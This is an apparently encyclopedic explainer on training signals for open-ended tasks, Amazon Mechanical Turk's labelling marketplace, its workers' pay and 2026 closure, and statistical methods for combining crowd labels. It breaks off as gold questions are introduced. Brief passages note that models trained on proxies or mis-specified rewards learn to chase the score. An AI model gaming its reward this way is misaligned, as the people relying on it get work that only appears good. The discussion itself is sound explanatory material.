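# Training Data for Open-Ended Tasks and the Role of Crowdsourced Human Labellers

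## What makes a task open-ended, and why does that matter for training data?

A machine learning system learns a task from training data, which usually consists of examples, such as photographs, questions or draft essays, and their labels. A label is any judgement attached to an example for training, such as a category, a score, a preference between two drafts, or a complete model answer. The people who produce labels are called labellers. Many of them have been crowd workers since 2005, when Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace. Companies and researchers hire crowd workers task by task over the internet.

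Crowdsourced labelling suits tasks that a stranger can do correctly from brief instructions, such as marking which photographs contain a cat. It suits open-ended tasks much less well, such as advising on a medical decision, designing a building, or choosing which charity to fund. Good labels for these tasks are hard to get at any price.

### Where a training signal comes from

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Each adjustment needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei observed in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that mathematical work on machine learning usually starts with this signal given, but in practice it "has to come from somewhere".

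A language model can learn an open-ended task from labellers' demonstrations, preference labels or scores. In a demonstration, a labeller performs the task, say by writing a summary, and training raises the probability that the model will produce that text in response to the same request. To give a preference label, a labeller reads two outputs and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores the main model's output during training. A labeller can also score a single output, and a model can learn to predict that score or to produce outputs that score highly.

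A verifiable reward needs no labeller at the moment of scoring. A program runs tests on the model's code, or compares its final answer with a stored one. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the version for mathematics as

r(x, y) = 1[ans(y) ≡ a(x)]

where x is the prompt, y the model's response, ans(y) the final answer extracted from the response, and a(x) the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Nothing else about the response counts, including whether anyone could follow it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this stage of training, sums up the division of labour: demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement against a program.

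Each of these signals depends on a person who can tell good work from bad, but the knowledge that person needs varies a good deal. A demonstrator has to be able to do the task. A labeller giving a preference only has to recognise the better of two attempts. Scoring requires more, since a seven from one labeller should mean roughly the same as a seven from another. Whoever builds a verifiable reward has to put their judgement into the tests or answer key before training begins, stating the standard so fully that a machine can apply it without further help.

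Some tasks are too complex for any of these methods. OpenAI's examples were designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security, which no single person can perform or judge as a whole. A model cannot learn such a task without a training signal, and if the signal is wrong, it learns some other behaviour, which Christiano and Amodei warned is sometimes dangerous.

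### Closed and open-ended tasks

In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research non-profit Ought, illustrated the distinction by contrasting winning a game of Go with designing a great board game, raising a company's revenue with raising the value it creates for the world, and persuading someone to buy a book with finding a book that will help them. Anyone can check whether the first task in each pair succeeded by looking at the final position on the Go board, the accounts or the receipt. Much of the work of designing a great board game is finding out what would count as success. The game should be fun, and perhaps it should also help people socialise, but then somebody has to define what helping people socialise means.

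In these pairs, revenue is a proxy for value, and a sale is a proxy for a helpful book. Stuhlmüller worried that machine learning could train only on the proxies, and that the gap between them and what people care about would grow. His mild early example was Facebook's feed, which maximised users' attention regardless of what the feed was worth to them.

A task is closed if its possible answers are few and known, or if a machine can check the result. An open-ended task has no fixed set of acceptable answers, no quick, agreed check of success, and no complete specification, meaning a statement of what counts as doing the task well that is complete enough for a stranger to apply. Whether a task is open-ended doesn't depend on how hard it is. Go is closed but extremely hard, while most people can write a decent letter to a bereaved friend, which is a very open-ended task.

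In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) examined a similar distinction and concluded that it had no sharp boundary. He listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it, which closely resembles a verifiable reward. The solver must also be able to represent every state it might reach, every move it might consider and all the knowledge it might acquire. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation must reflect the laws of nature exactly. All of this must take a practical amount of computation.

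Very few problems are well structured on Simon's account. Even chess isn't, because no player can compute the best move, although one exists in principle. A chess program instead maximises a rough evaluation of the position, and may still lose. Simon concluded that the problems people face in the world are ill structured, and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

A good move in Go is as hard to certify as a good move in chess. For the purposes of training data, though, Go is still a closed task, because the result of a finished game is easy to check without a judge. A program can also play as many games as its owner will pay for.

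Simon concluded optimistically that artificial intelligence would need no new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, a review of about 40 years of later research, supports this conclusion, with the qualification that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. But Simon was asking how a solver finds a solution. The architect in his main example recalls the tests for a good house from long-term memory as the design proceeds. Someone training a model has to find a source for those tests, and Simon's paper offers little help with that.

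The choice of signal has measurable effects. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small language model with the same learning algorithm and number of prompts (5,000), but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. A copy trained on competition mathematics with an answer-checker averaged 45 on mathematics and science benchmarks and 72 on code. A copy trained on open-ended chat with a reward model scored about the same, at 46 and 69. On open-ended conversation, however, the chat-trained copy scored 70 and the checker-trained copy 47. Another model, trained with an answer-checker on 46 times as many prompts, also scored about 47, so more checkable data did not help.

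Some skill did carry over from mathematics to conversation, since the model had started at about 15. A language model scored the conversations, and a reward model built on human preferences may simply favour the same qualities as that judge. However, most of the gap remained (77 against 63) when the researchers adjusted for length and formatting on one of the two conversation benchmarks.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that a single check suits open-ended tasks badly because many different responses can be valid, and each may satisfy one part of the request while neglecting another. A pass-or-fail mark cannot show whether a response was invalid, incomplete or just badly presented.

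### A cat and an eye operation

Stuhlmüller's running example was a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Comparing this question with one that crowd workers answer easily shows what makes it hard to label.

| | Is there a cat in this picture? | Should I have laser eye surgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One image | Eye measurements, medical history, job, savings, attitude to risk; much of it only the patient knows |
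| Possible answers | Yes or no | Yes, no, wait, or consider another procedure, each for better or worse reasons |
| Check | Look again | Years of living with the result |
| Stopping point | A glance | None; there is always another trial to read or surgeon to ask |
| Cost of a second opinion | Seconds of anyone's time | A specialist's appointment, and the patient's whole story over again |

Suppose a labeller has to choose between two answers Stuhlmüller offered to the question of whether to have eye surgery. One is no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other is yes, because the surgery will pay for itself over ten years. A labeller who knows nothing about eyes can go only by how the answers read, and they read equally well. An eye surgeon would catch a false claim about complications, but still wouldn't know how much this patient minds wearing glasses. The same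 answer may be right for one patient and wrong for another, so a labeller who sees only the text can't tell whether it is right for this one.

Waiting for the outcome does not settle it either. A patient who has the operation never finds out how ten years with glasses would have gone, and a happy patient may have taken a bad gamble and been lucky. Stuhlmüller illustrated the general point with charitable giving, where results can take a decade or longer to arrive and even then need interpretation. The person giving the reward could judge the reasoning behind a recommendation instead, but people delegate to experts because the experts know more, so that person is badly placed to check the reasoning too.

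He also assumed that the experts care only about the score they receive, which makes the problem harder. He granted that this was too simple for human experts, but it is close to literally true of a model in training, because training favours whatever earns the reward. As a solution, he proposed factored evaluation, which breaks the big question into smaller ones that a non-expert can check, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss.

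Ought (2019) wrote that people then knew how to train machine learning only where they had clear metrics or could easily give feedback on the outputs. The second condition has turned out to cover many tasks. The scores above show that training on open-ended chat works, and it works because people can easily say which of two replies they prefer. They could just as easily say which piece of surgical advice they preferred, but their preference would not establish whether the advice was sound.

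### Four sources of trouble

People call a task "subjective" or "hard to specify" for at least four reasons, and a method that addresses one may not help with the others.

Often, nobody has written the specification. Labellers asked to identify cats will disagree about whether to count a lynx, a cartoon cat, or a tail at the edge of the frame until the requester, the person who posts the task and pays for it, adds a line to the instructions. A fair amount of apparent subjectivity comes from gaps like these, though they can be expensive to fill. Simon's architect starts with little more than a family size and a budget, and discovers most of the requirements during the work. Thinking about the heating, for example, raises the questions of what indoor temperature to maintain and how cold the weather will get. Nobody disputes these requirements, but a client who had to list them all before the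 first sketch would be doing a good part of the architect's job.

In other cases nobody can write the specification, because the people who do the work well cannot explain how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowing. His first example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to say how and may even have a mistaken theory of it. People also recognise a familiar face at a glance, but when the British police of the day assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, the composite served only as one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

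Polanyi argued that teachers pass on such skills partly by pointing at examples, leaving the pupil to work out what the teacher cannot put into words. A labelled training set works in much the same way. The labeller marks each image as "cat" or "not a cat" without stating a rule, and the learning algorithm has to find one. Demonstrations and preference labels can therefore capture skills that people cannot describe, which is harder to do with written criteria. The risk is that the model learns a rule that fits all the examples but isn't the one the labeller had in mind.

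Builders of expert systems, programs that reason from rules obtained from experts, encountered the problem of tacit knowledge in the 1970s. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but held that painstaking work through many specific cases could bring the knowledge out. One of his examples was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers went through 100 cases with a specialist and derived 55 if-then rules that no medical textbook contained. This took under 50 hours of the specialist's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched the experts' roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined.

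PUFF is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Polanyi, because it suggests that experts sometimes cannot state a rule only because nobody has yet raised the right case. But a breathing test yields only a few measurements and a few possible diagnoses, and PUFF was judged by its agreement with an expert, which is much easier to obtain than evidence about how patients fared. In larger domains, interviewing experts was so slow that researchers began to refer to a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Learning from labelled examples avoids the interviews by having people judge cases and an algorithm infer the rule, but it can take thousands of judgements where PUFF needed 55 rules.

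The third problem, which even a perfect specification does not solve, is that people want different things. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called problems of social policy "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems of science. They argued that nobody can describe such problems definitively and, separately, that a plural society has no undisputed public good for a solution to serve. Suppose one transit planner wants frequent stops for elderly passengers, another wants fast trains for commuters, and each has written flawless instructions. A labeller could apply either set, but choosing between them means deciding whose interests count, and hiring more labellers will not settle that. Averaging their labels may even favour a line that suits neither group.

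Finally, the result may be clear but come too late to use in training. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, each training run took about three hours and went through 60 rounds, with 1,024 new answers to score in each, or more than five scores a second. If the answers had been recommendations about eye surgery, and the reward had depended on how patients were doing ten years later, the run would have taken 600 years, because each round's answers come from the model as updated in the previous round. In practice, the training signal is someone's immediate opinion of the answer instead of the outcome. Such a label measures how good the advice looks to the reader, who may be a crowd worker with only a minute to judge it.

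## How did Amazon Mechanical Turk supply labels, and what became of it?

People earned small sums on Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks that computers could not yet do well, such as tagging photographs, transcribing recordings and answering surveys. The marketplace ran from late 2005 until September 30, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon first built it to help label data for its own online store. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a human master hidden inside. Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries in its documentation, but did not disclose how many were still active at the end.

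In *Turkopticon*, a history of organising among Mechanical Turk workers, Irani (2025) estimates that the marketplace cut the time needed to contract out a job from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

### One task, from posting to payment

Suppose a requester has 1,000 photographs and wants to know which show a cat. She writes a template, which is a web form containing a few lines of instructions, a question and a space for a photograph. The system makes a copy of the form for each photograph, and each copy is a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. She sets the reward and the number of workers who should answer each question. Before publishing the tasks, she can test them in a simulated version of the site, which Amazon's *Creating a HIT* calls the sandbox.

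If she pays three workers five cents each per photograph, the workers receive $150 in total. Under the rates in Amazon's *Pricing*, she also owes Amazon a 20 per cent fee, or $30. Ten workers per photograph would cost her $500 in rewards and $200 in fees, because Amazon charged a further 20 per cent on any task with ten or more workers. The minimum fee was one cent per answer, so each answer to a one-cent task cost two cents. Amazon announced the surcharge in a 2015 email, reproduced in SPSP's *Mechanical Turk quadruples survey fees mturkgate ensues* (2015). In the email, Amazon estimated that requesters sought ten or more workers for under 0.3 per cent of tasks, and that most of those tasks were surveys and market research.

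The requester can also restrict who may do the work. A common qualification was an approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted, often with a threshold of 95 per cent. Others were based on the worker's location or the number of tasks they had completed.

A worker who meets the requirements sees the task in a list, with its description and reward, and can accept it. Accepting creates an assignment for that worker alone. If the worker returns it or runs out of time, the assignment goes back on the list for someone else, according to Amazon's *Retrieving HIT status*. Otherwise the worker submits an answer, which the requester can read and save to a file before approving or rejecting it. Approval releases the payment, and the worker gets nothing for rejected work. If the requester doesn't decide, the system approves the work, normally after 30 days.

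This design suits some jobs much better than others. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, logged millions of tasks and found that the median submitted task took 41 seconds. At that length, everything the worker needs has to be on the page. Workers could write to a requester with questions, but nobody paid them for that time. The requester also has to be able to recognise a bad answer later, or at least notice when one worker's answer differs from the others'.

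A photograph of a cat meets all these conditions, but the question of whether a patient should have laser eye surgery meets none of them. With a fixed reward, a labeller who spent longer on the patient's history would also earn less per hour.

### ImageNet

The best-known dataset built using the marketplace is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton began in 2007 to train and test image-recognition programs. The group took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. It aimed to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun categories.

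The ImageNet team first hired undergraduates to label images. In *Where have we been?*, a retrospective talk, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) reconstructed the calculation that ended this plan. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate photographs per category and three people checking each one, the project needed 1.2 billion judgements, or about 19 years of non-stop work at two judgements a second. The team also considered automating part of the work, but machine-made labels could only have been as good as the best algorithms of the time, which the dataset was supposed to improve on. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled images for the project through Mechanical Turk.

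To build *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the researchers searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and collected over 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Only about one in ten showed the right object. Mechanical Turk workers then saw a set of candidates with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each image contained the object.

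Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so the researchers collected several votes per photograph, and the number needed depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people voted on an initial sample of photographs. The researchers used these votes to build a table showing how likely a photograph was to belong to the category after any given pattern of votes. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97 per cent likely that a photograph showed a cat, but only 83 per cent likely that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining photographs, the system collected votes until the probability passed a set threshold.

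The first release contained 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 categories. A separate group of people checked a random sample of 80 categories and judged 99.7 per cent of the photographs correct. This figure does not count correct photographs that the voters rejected, but each category had thousands of candidates, so the researchers could lose some and still have enough.

ImageNet grew to 15 million photographs, and an annual competition based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. Programs could make five guesses about each photograph. The share of photographs for which all five were wrong fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016. Fei-Fei and Deng listed the revival of neural networks among the project's unexpected outcomes.

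The workers did a large but narrow part of the job. Lexicographers had already chosen and defined the categories, and search engines had found the candidate photographs, so the workers only had to answer a yes-or-no question. Even so, the method failed for some categories. Deng and colleagues mention "two-year-old horse" as hard to illustrate, and for some categories no photograph received a majority of votes. More votes would not have helped much there, because a photograph doesn't show the information needed to decide, such as the horse's date of birth.

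### Four amateurs for one expert

ImageNet showed that crowds could label data on a very large scale. Language researchers wanted to know whether untrained workers could replace the linguists and other specialists who usually labelled their data. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008) by repeating five labelling jobs that already had reference labels and collecting ten independent answers for each item.

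| Job | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline from 0 to 100 | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.67 average correlation with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in a previous study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 90% correct | 91–96% agreement between experts |
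| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose which sense of "president" a text uses | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

The whole experiment produced 21,690 labels for $25.82. On the headlines, one worker was clearly worse than one expert, but the average of four workers agreed with the experts about as well as another expert did. Matching an expert took two workers for anger, disgust and sadness and nine for surprise, while even ten fell slightly short for fear. In the "president" job, most workers disagreed with the reference label only once, by nine to one, and they were right, because the label had classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

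Snow and colleagues also used each kind of label to train a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings (six emotions, plus how positive or negative the headline was), training on one worker's answer per headline worked better than training on a single expert's answers. They suggested that a program trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's consistent quirks, while crowd labels come from many people, whose quirks partly cancel out.

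The experiment doesn't show that four amateurs can match one expert on tasks in general, because the researchers deliberately picked jobs that untrained people could learn quickly. They allowed only multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range, and they simplified one of the jobs. The original labellers of the event data chose among fourteen relations between events, such as "during" and "includes", while the crowd saw only pairs already known to be strictly before or after. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can't add knowledge that none of the workers has. Rating the anger in a headline didn't require specialist knowledge, because every fluent reader already knows roughly how an angry headline sounds.

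### How far research relied on crowds

Crowds soon became a standard source of labels in language research, although papers often said little about them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks described in 1,603 papers, which were published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences and in a leading journal of natural language processing (NLP). Crowd workers from all platforms combined did 46.7 per cent of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021, and 25.0 per cent of those in papers from 2022 to 2025.

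These shares are approximate. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and its answers about who did the labelling matched the researchers' agreed answers only 59 per cent of the time (two people matched each other 66 per cent of the time). The search terms also included "crowdsourcing" and "MTurk", which probably inflated the crowd's share in both periods. Neither problem obviously explains why that share fell by almost half.

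The number of crowdsourced tasks rose from 358 to 476, while tasks done by other specified groups, such as students, specialists and hired assistants, rose much faster, from 247 to 1,009. Tasks that needed no special knowledge fell from 58.5 to 32.2 per cent of the total, and tasks done by people with a high level of relevant expertise rose from 19.2 to 37.2 per cent.

### What the workers earned

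Crowd labels were cheap mainly because the workers earned very little. In the word-similarity job, Snow and colleagues offered two cents for a set of 30 ratings. A worker who spent five seconds on each rating would have made 48 cents an hour.

The most detailed record of earnings comes from Hara and colleagues, who logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers from September 2014 to January 2017, using a browser plug-in that the workers chose to install. They divided each worker's rewards by the time between accepting tasks and submitting or returning them. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and about 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Some workers held several tasks open at once, so this method overcounted their hours, but correcting for the overlap raised the median only to $2.11.

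The average requester, however, paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be true because that average counts a requester who posted one task the same as the one who posted 405,709, and the requesters who posted the most tasks tended to pay the least. Pay also varied by type of task. The median was $1.24 an hour for transcribing data and $10.30 for evaluating videos.

Much of the workers' time was unpaid. They returned 12.8 per cent of the tasks they accepted, and these made up almost a third of the recorded hours. That may overstate the loss, since half the returned tasks lasted under 30 seconds and a few very long ones, which workers may have left open, raised the total. The plug-in could not record why workers gave up, but the researchers suggest that possible reasons include unclear instructions and broken forms. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks. In *Fair payment*, Turkopticon,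 the workers' organisation whose history Irani tells, also counts all breaks and the time workers spent checking which payments had arrived as unpaid work time.

Information about pay in later years is less complete. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers from 2022 to 2025 stated an actual amount for 31.8 per cent of labelling tasks and gave no information about pay for 36.7 per cent, down from 62.5 per cent in the previous four years. These figures cover all labellers, including students and specialists.

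### Rejections and reputations

Workers lost little pay to rejection. Among the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see, requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent. The greater risk was to a worker's approval rate. If a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester rejects a batch of 60, the approval rate drops to 94.3 per cent. The worker can then no longer take any task that requires a rate of 95 per cent. More than a third of the logged tasks had a requirement of this kind. Fear of rejection may partly explain the low rejection rate, because workers who are unsure about a task can protect their record by returning it unpaid.

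Amazon advised requesters to reject work only when the worker had clearly made no effort, and never because the instructions were unclear. But requesters made that decision themselves, and they already had the answers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, a 2023 survey of workers, found that they were very worried about their approval rates and considered several common quality controls unfair or useless. When a task had a minimum response time, for example, workers often just did something else until it had passed. Some requesters accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which excluded everyone who had joined after 2019, because Amazon no longer awarded it.

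These conditions matter for the labels as well as the workers. If an item is ambiguous, a worker who fears rejection has a reason to guess what the requester expects, or to leave the item to someone less cautious. This does little harm when the item is a cat photograph, but on a question where thoughtful people disagree, it could remove the answers the requester would most want to see.

Requesters could screen workers by reputation, but Amazon gave workers no equivalent way to screen requesters. In 2009, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers review requesters and read other people's reviews while choosing tasks. At its peak, 20,000 workers used it each month. After ten years, Irani concluded that the reviews had helped workers avoid bad requesters but had not changed the policies that caused the harm, and that Amazon had in effect left volunteers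 to look after workers. From 2019, Turkopticon operated as an advocacy organisation run by workers.

Amazon's terms classed Mechanical Turk workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage in the United States. American competition law treats contractors as separate businesses, so workers who agreed on a common rate risked being accused of price fixing.

### Was the work freely chosen?

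Amazon and its supporters argued that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job, and others added that the workers chose to accept the pay. These arguments have some merit, since workers could decline any task and work from home at any hour. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser, started in 2008 while on maternity leave and went full time in 2012 after losing her job, so that she could care for her son, who has special needs. She told CNBC that the work provided meaningful income with flexible hours.

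In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), Krystal Kauffman, another organiser and former full-time worker, answered the argument. She joined in 2015, when a serious illness forced her to work from home and few employers offered remote jobs, and she writes that she "had no meaningful choice". Many of the people who needed this flexibility were carers, single parents or people with disabilities, who faced barriers to ordinary employment. They carried the platform's risks and had little say over its rules. Besides mass rejections, Kauffman describes faulty algorithms that suspended accounts, and security checks that could ban members of one household for sharing an internet connection.

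Kauffman does not dispute that the work was flexible, but she denies that accepting it shows the terms were fair, and on this she seems to be right. A person with no other income may accept two dollars an hour because the alternative is nothing. The argument from choice also assumes that workers could compare tasks. Amazon told requesters that workers would skip a task if the reward looked unreasonable for the effort, but Hara and colleagues found that workers could not easily tell in advance which low-reward tasks would pay well by the hour. A worker who discovered halfway through that a task paid poorly had to finish it at that rate or return it for no pay.

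### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026. On August 25, it announced in a yellow banner on the site that the whole marketplace would close. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed users on August 27, and the marketplace closed permanently on September 30.

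The banner said only that Amazon had made the decision "following an assessment", and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that the company gave no specific reason. Pawloski thought the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to competitors. By then, language models could also do much of the simple work, and some workers were using them to complete their tasks. Any of these could have contributed, but Amazon has confirmed none of them.

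According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject work already submitted, after which the system approved the rest. The closure also removed the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that companies had used to order labels and human checks of machine output.

Amazon did not name a replacement. Pawloski told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies still depended on the marketplace and had to find another supplier within about five weeks. The main alternatives were Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor, newer firms that sell access to selected workers and specialists. Nobody has published figures on where requesters went.

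## How are reliable labels made from unreliable answers?

Vote-counting in ImageNet and averaging in Snow and colleagues' experiment both rely on workers making different mistakes. Requesters can get more reliable labels by estimating each worker's accuracy, testing workers, or paying in a way that makes honest answers profitable. Most of these methods need a short list of possible answers, which open-ended tasks don't have.

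### Counting votes

Majority voting takes whichever answer most workers gave. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question about a photograph, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five workers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. So five workers who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce labels that are right about 84 per cent of the time. Eleven such workers would reach 92 per cent.

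Majority voting makes labels less accurate if the workers are wrong more often than right. If five independent workers are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, and adding more workers lowers this further.

The calculation multiplies the workers' chances together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. In practice, almost everyone gets certain photographs wrong. Suppose workers must say whether each photograph shows a Burmese cat, and a quarter of the photographs show a similar breed. Workers are right 90 per cent of the time on the ordinary photographs but only 10 per cent of the time on the lookalikes, so their average accuracy is still 70 per cent. But a majority of five gets nearly all the ordinary photographs right and nearly all the lookalikes wrong. Its accuracy is about 75 per cent, and hiring a hundred workers would leave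 it there.

### Weighing the voters

A majority vote also gives every worker's answer equal weight. A requester would like to give better workers more weight, but identifying them seems to require the correct answers, which she is paying the workers to provide.

Medical statisticians had the same problem with patient records, which contain measurement errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) ranks Dawid and Skene's model among the most influential probabilistic models in crowdsourcing.

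The method describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. Here is one for a cautious worker who says "cat" only when sure:

| | Says "cat" | Says "not a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows a cat | 60% | 40% |
| Photograph shows no cat | 1% | 99% |

When this worker says "cat", that is strong evidence, because the worker is 60 times as likely to say it when there is a cat as when there isn't. "Not a cat" is much weaker evidence, because the worker is only about 2.5 times as likely to say it when there is no cat as when there is one. A worker who says "cat" to everything would have 100 per cent in both rows of the first column, so their answers would be no evidence. A majority vote would count all these answers equally.

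At the start the requester has neither the matrices nor the true labels, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Make a first guess at each label from the votes. If two of three workers say "cat", the photograph starts as 67 per cent likely to show one.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and fill in each worker's confusion matrix by counting. Count how common each label is, too.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each photograph.
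4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The formula for the recalculation is

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, a₁) × C₂(k, a₂) × …

where π(k) is the share of photographs with label k, and C₁(k, a₁) is the probability that worker 1 gives the answer a₁ when the true label is k. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, documents the same two alternating steps in its label-combining software. In *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022), the procedure stops when a round changes the likelihood, a measure of how well the estimates fit the answers, by less than one millionth.

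Suppose that after one round Ann agrees with the provisional labels 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Cal 60 per cent each, whether or not there is a cat. Ann says a new photograph shows a cat, while Ben and Cal say it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. A worker with accuracy p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

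which is known as the log-odds. Ann's weight is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Ben and Cal have log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 each, or 0.81 together, so Ann wins. If half of all the photographs show cats, the odds are four to one that she is right, and it would take six workers like Ben to outvote her. Someone who flips a coin has no weight, and someone who is right 40 per cent of the time has a negative weight, so their "cat" counts slightly against there being a cat.

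All this still assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If most workers mistake the lookalikes for Burmese cats, the few who can tell the difference will keep disagreeing with the provisional labels. The method will rate these experts as inaccurate and give their answers less weight.

The method also needs at least three labellers, or some outside information. On a yes-or-no question, two labellers can produce only four combinations of answers. The frequencies of those combinations provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: how common "yes" is, and two error rates for each labeller. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two labellers, both language models classifying code, and takes its starting values from 400 human labels.

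### Agreement beyond chance

When requesters can't measure accuracy, they usually report inter-annotator agreement instead. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading if one answer is much more common than the others.

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) studied AI image generators that confuse the meanings of a word, for example by drawing both the animal and the sports equipment when asked for a "bat". Crowd workers said which meanings each image showed, and they found more than one in about 5 per cent of images. An AI model given the same job agreed with the crowd on about 92 per cent of images, but two people who each flagged a random 5 per cent would agree on 90.5 per cent (0.95² + 0.05²). The correlation between the model's judgements and the crowd's was only 0.25 to 0.37, depending on the prompt.

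Chance-corrected statistics, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, deal with this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two labellers each flag 5 per cent of images, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so agreement of 92 per cent gives a kappa of only (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16.

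Correcting for chance agreement can also change how reliable the answers look on more balanced questions. For *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three Mechanical Turk workers answer each question while imagining themselves as online shoppers. Asked whether they would want to see more products like those they had just viewed, all three gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, after the researchers had merged the options into two. Asked whether a shopper who valued a certain feature would buy a certain product, all three agreed 35 per cent of the time. Three people flipping coins would agree 25 per cent of the time, so the kappas are roughly 0.6 and 0.1.

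The researchers called the question about features their most subjective one. A majority vote among three workers still produces a label for every such question, and someone who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell that the vote was close to random.

Workers who share a misconception agree perfectly, so labels with a high kappa can still be wrong. Kappa can also be low when every worker is careful, because some disagreement isn't error.

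### Testing the workers

A requester can also try to remove bad workers, usually with gold questions, which have known answers but look like any other task. Some requesters use gold questions to screen workers before the paid work begins, and others mix them into the paid work.

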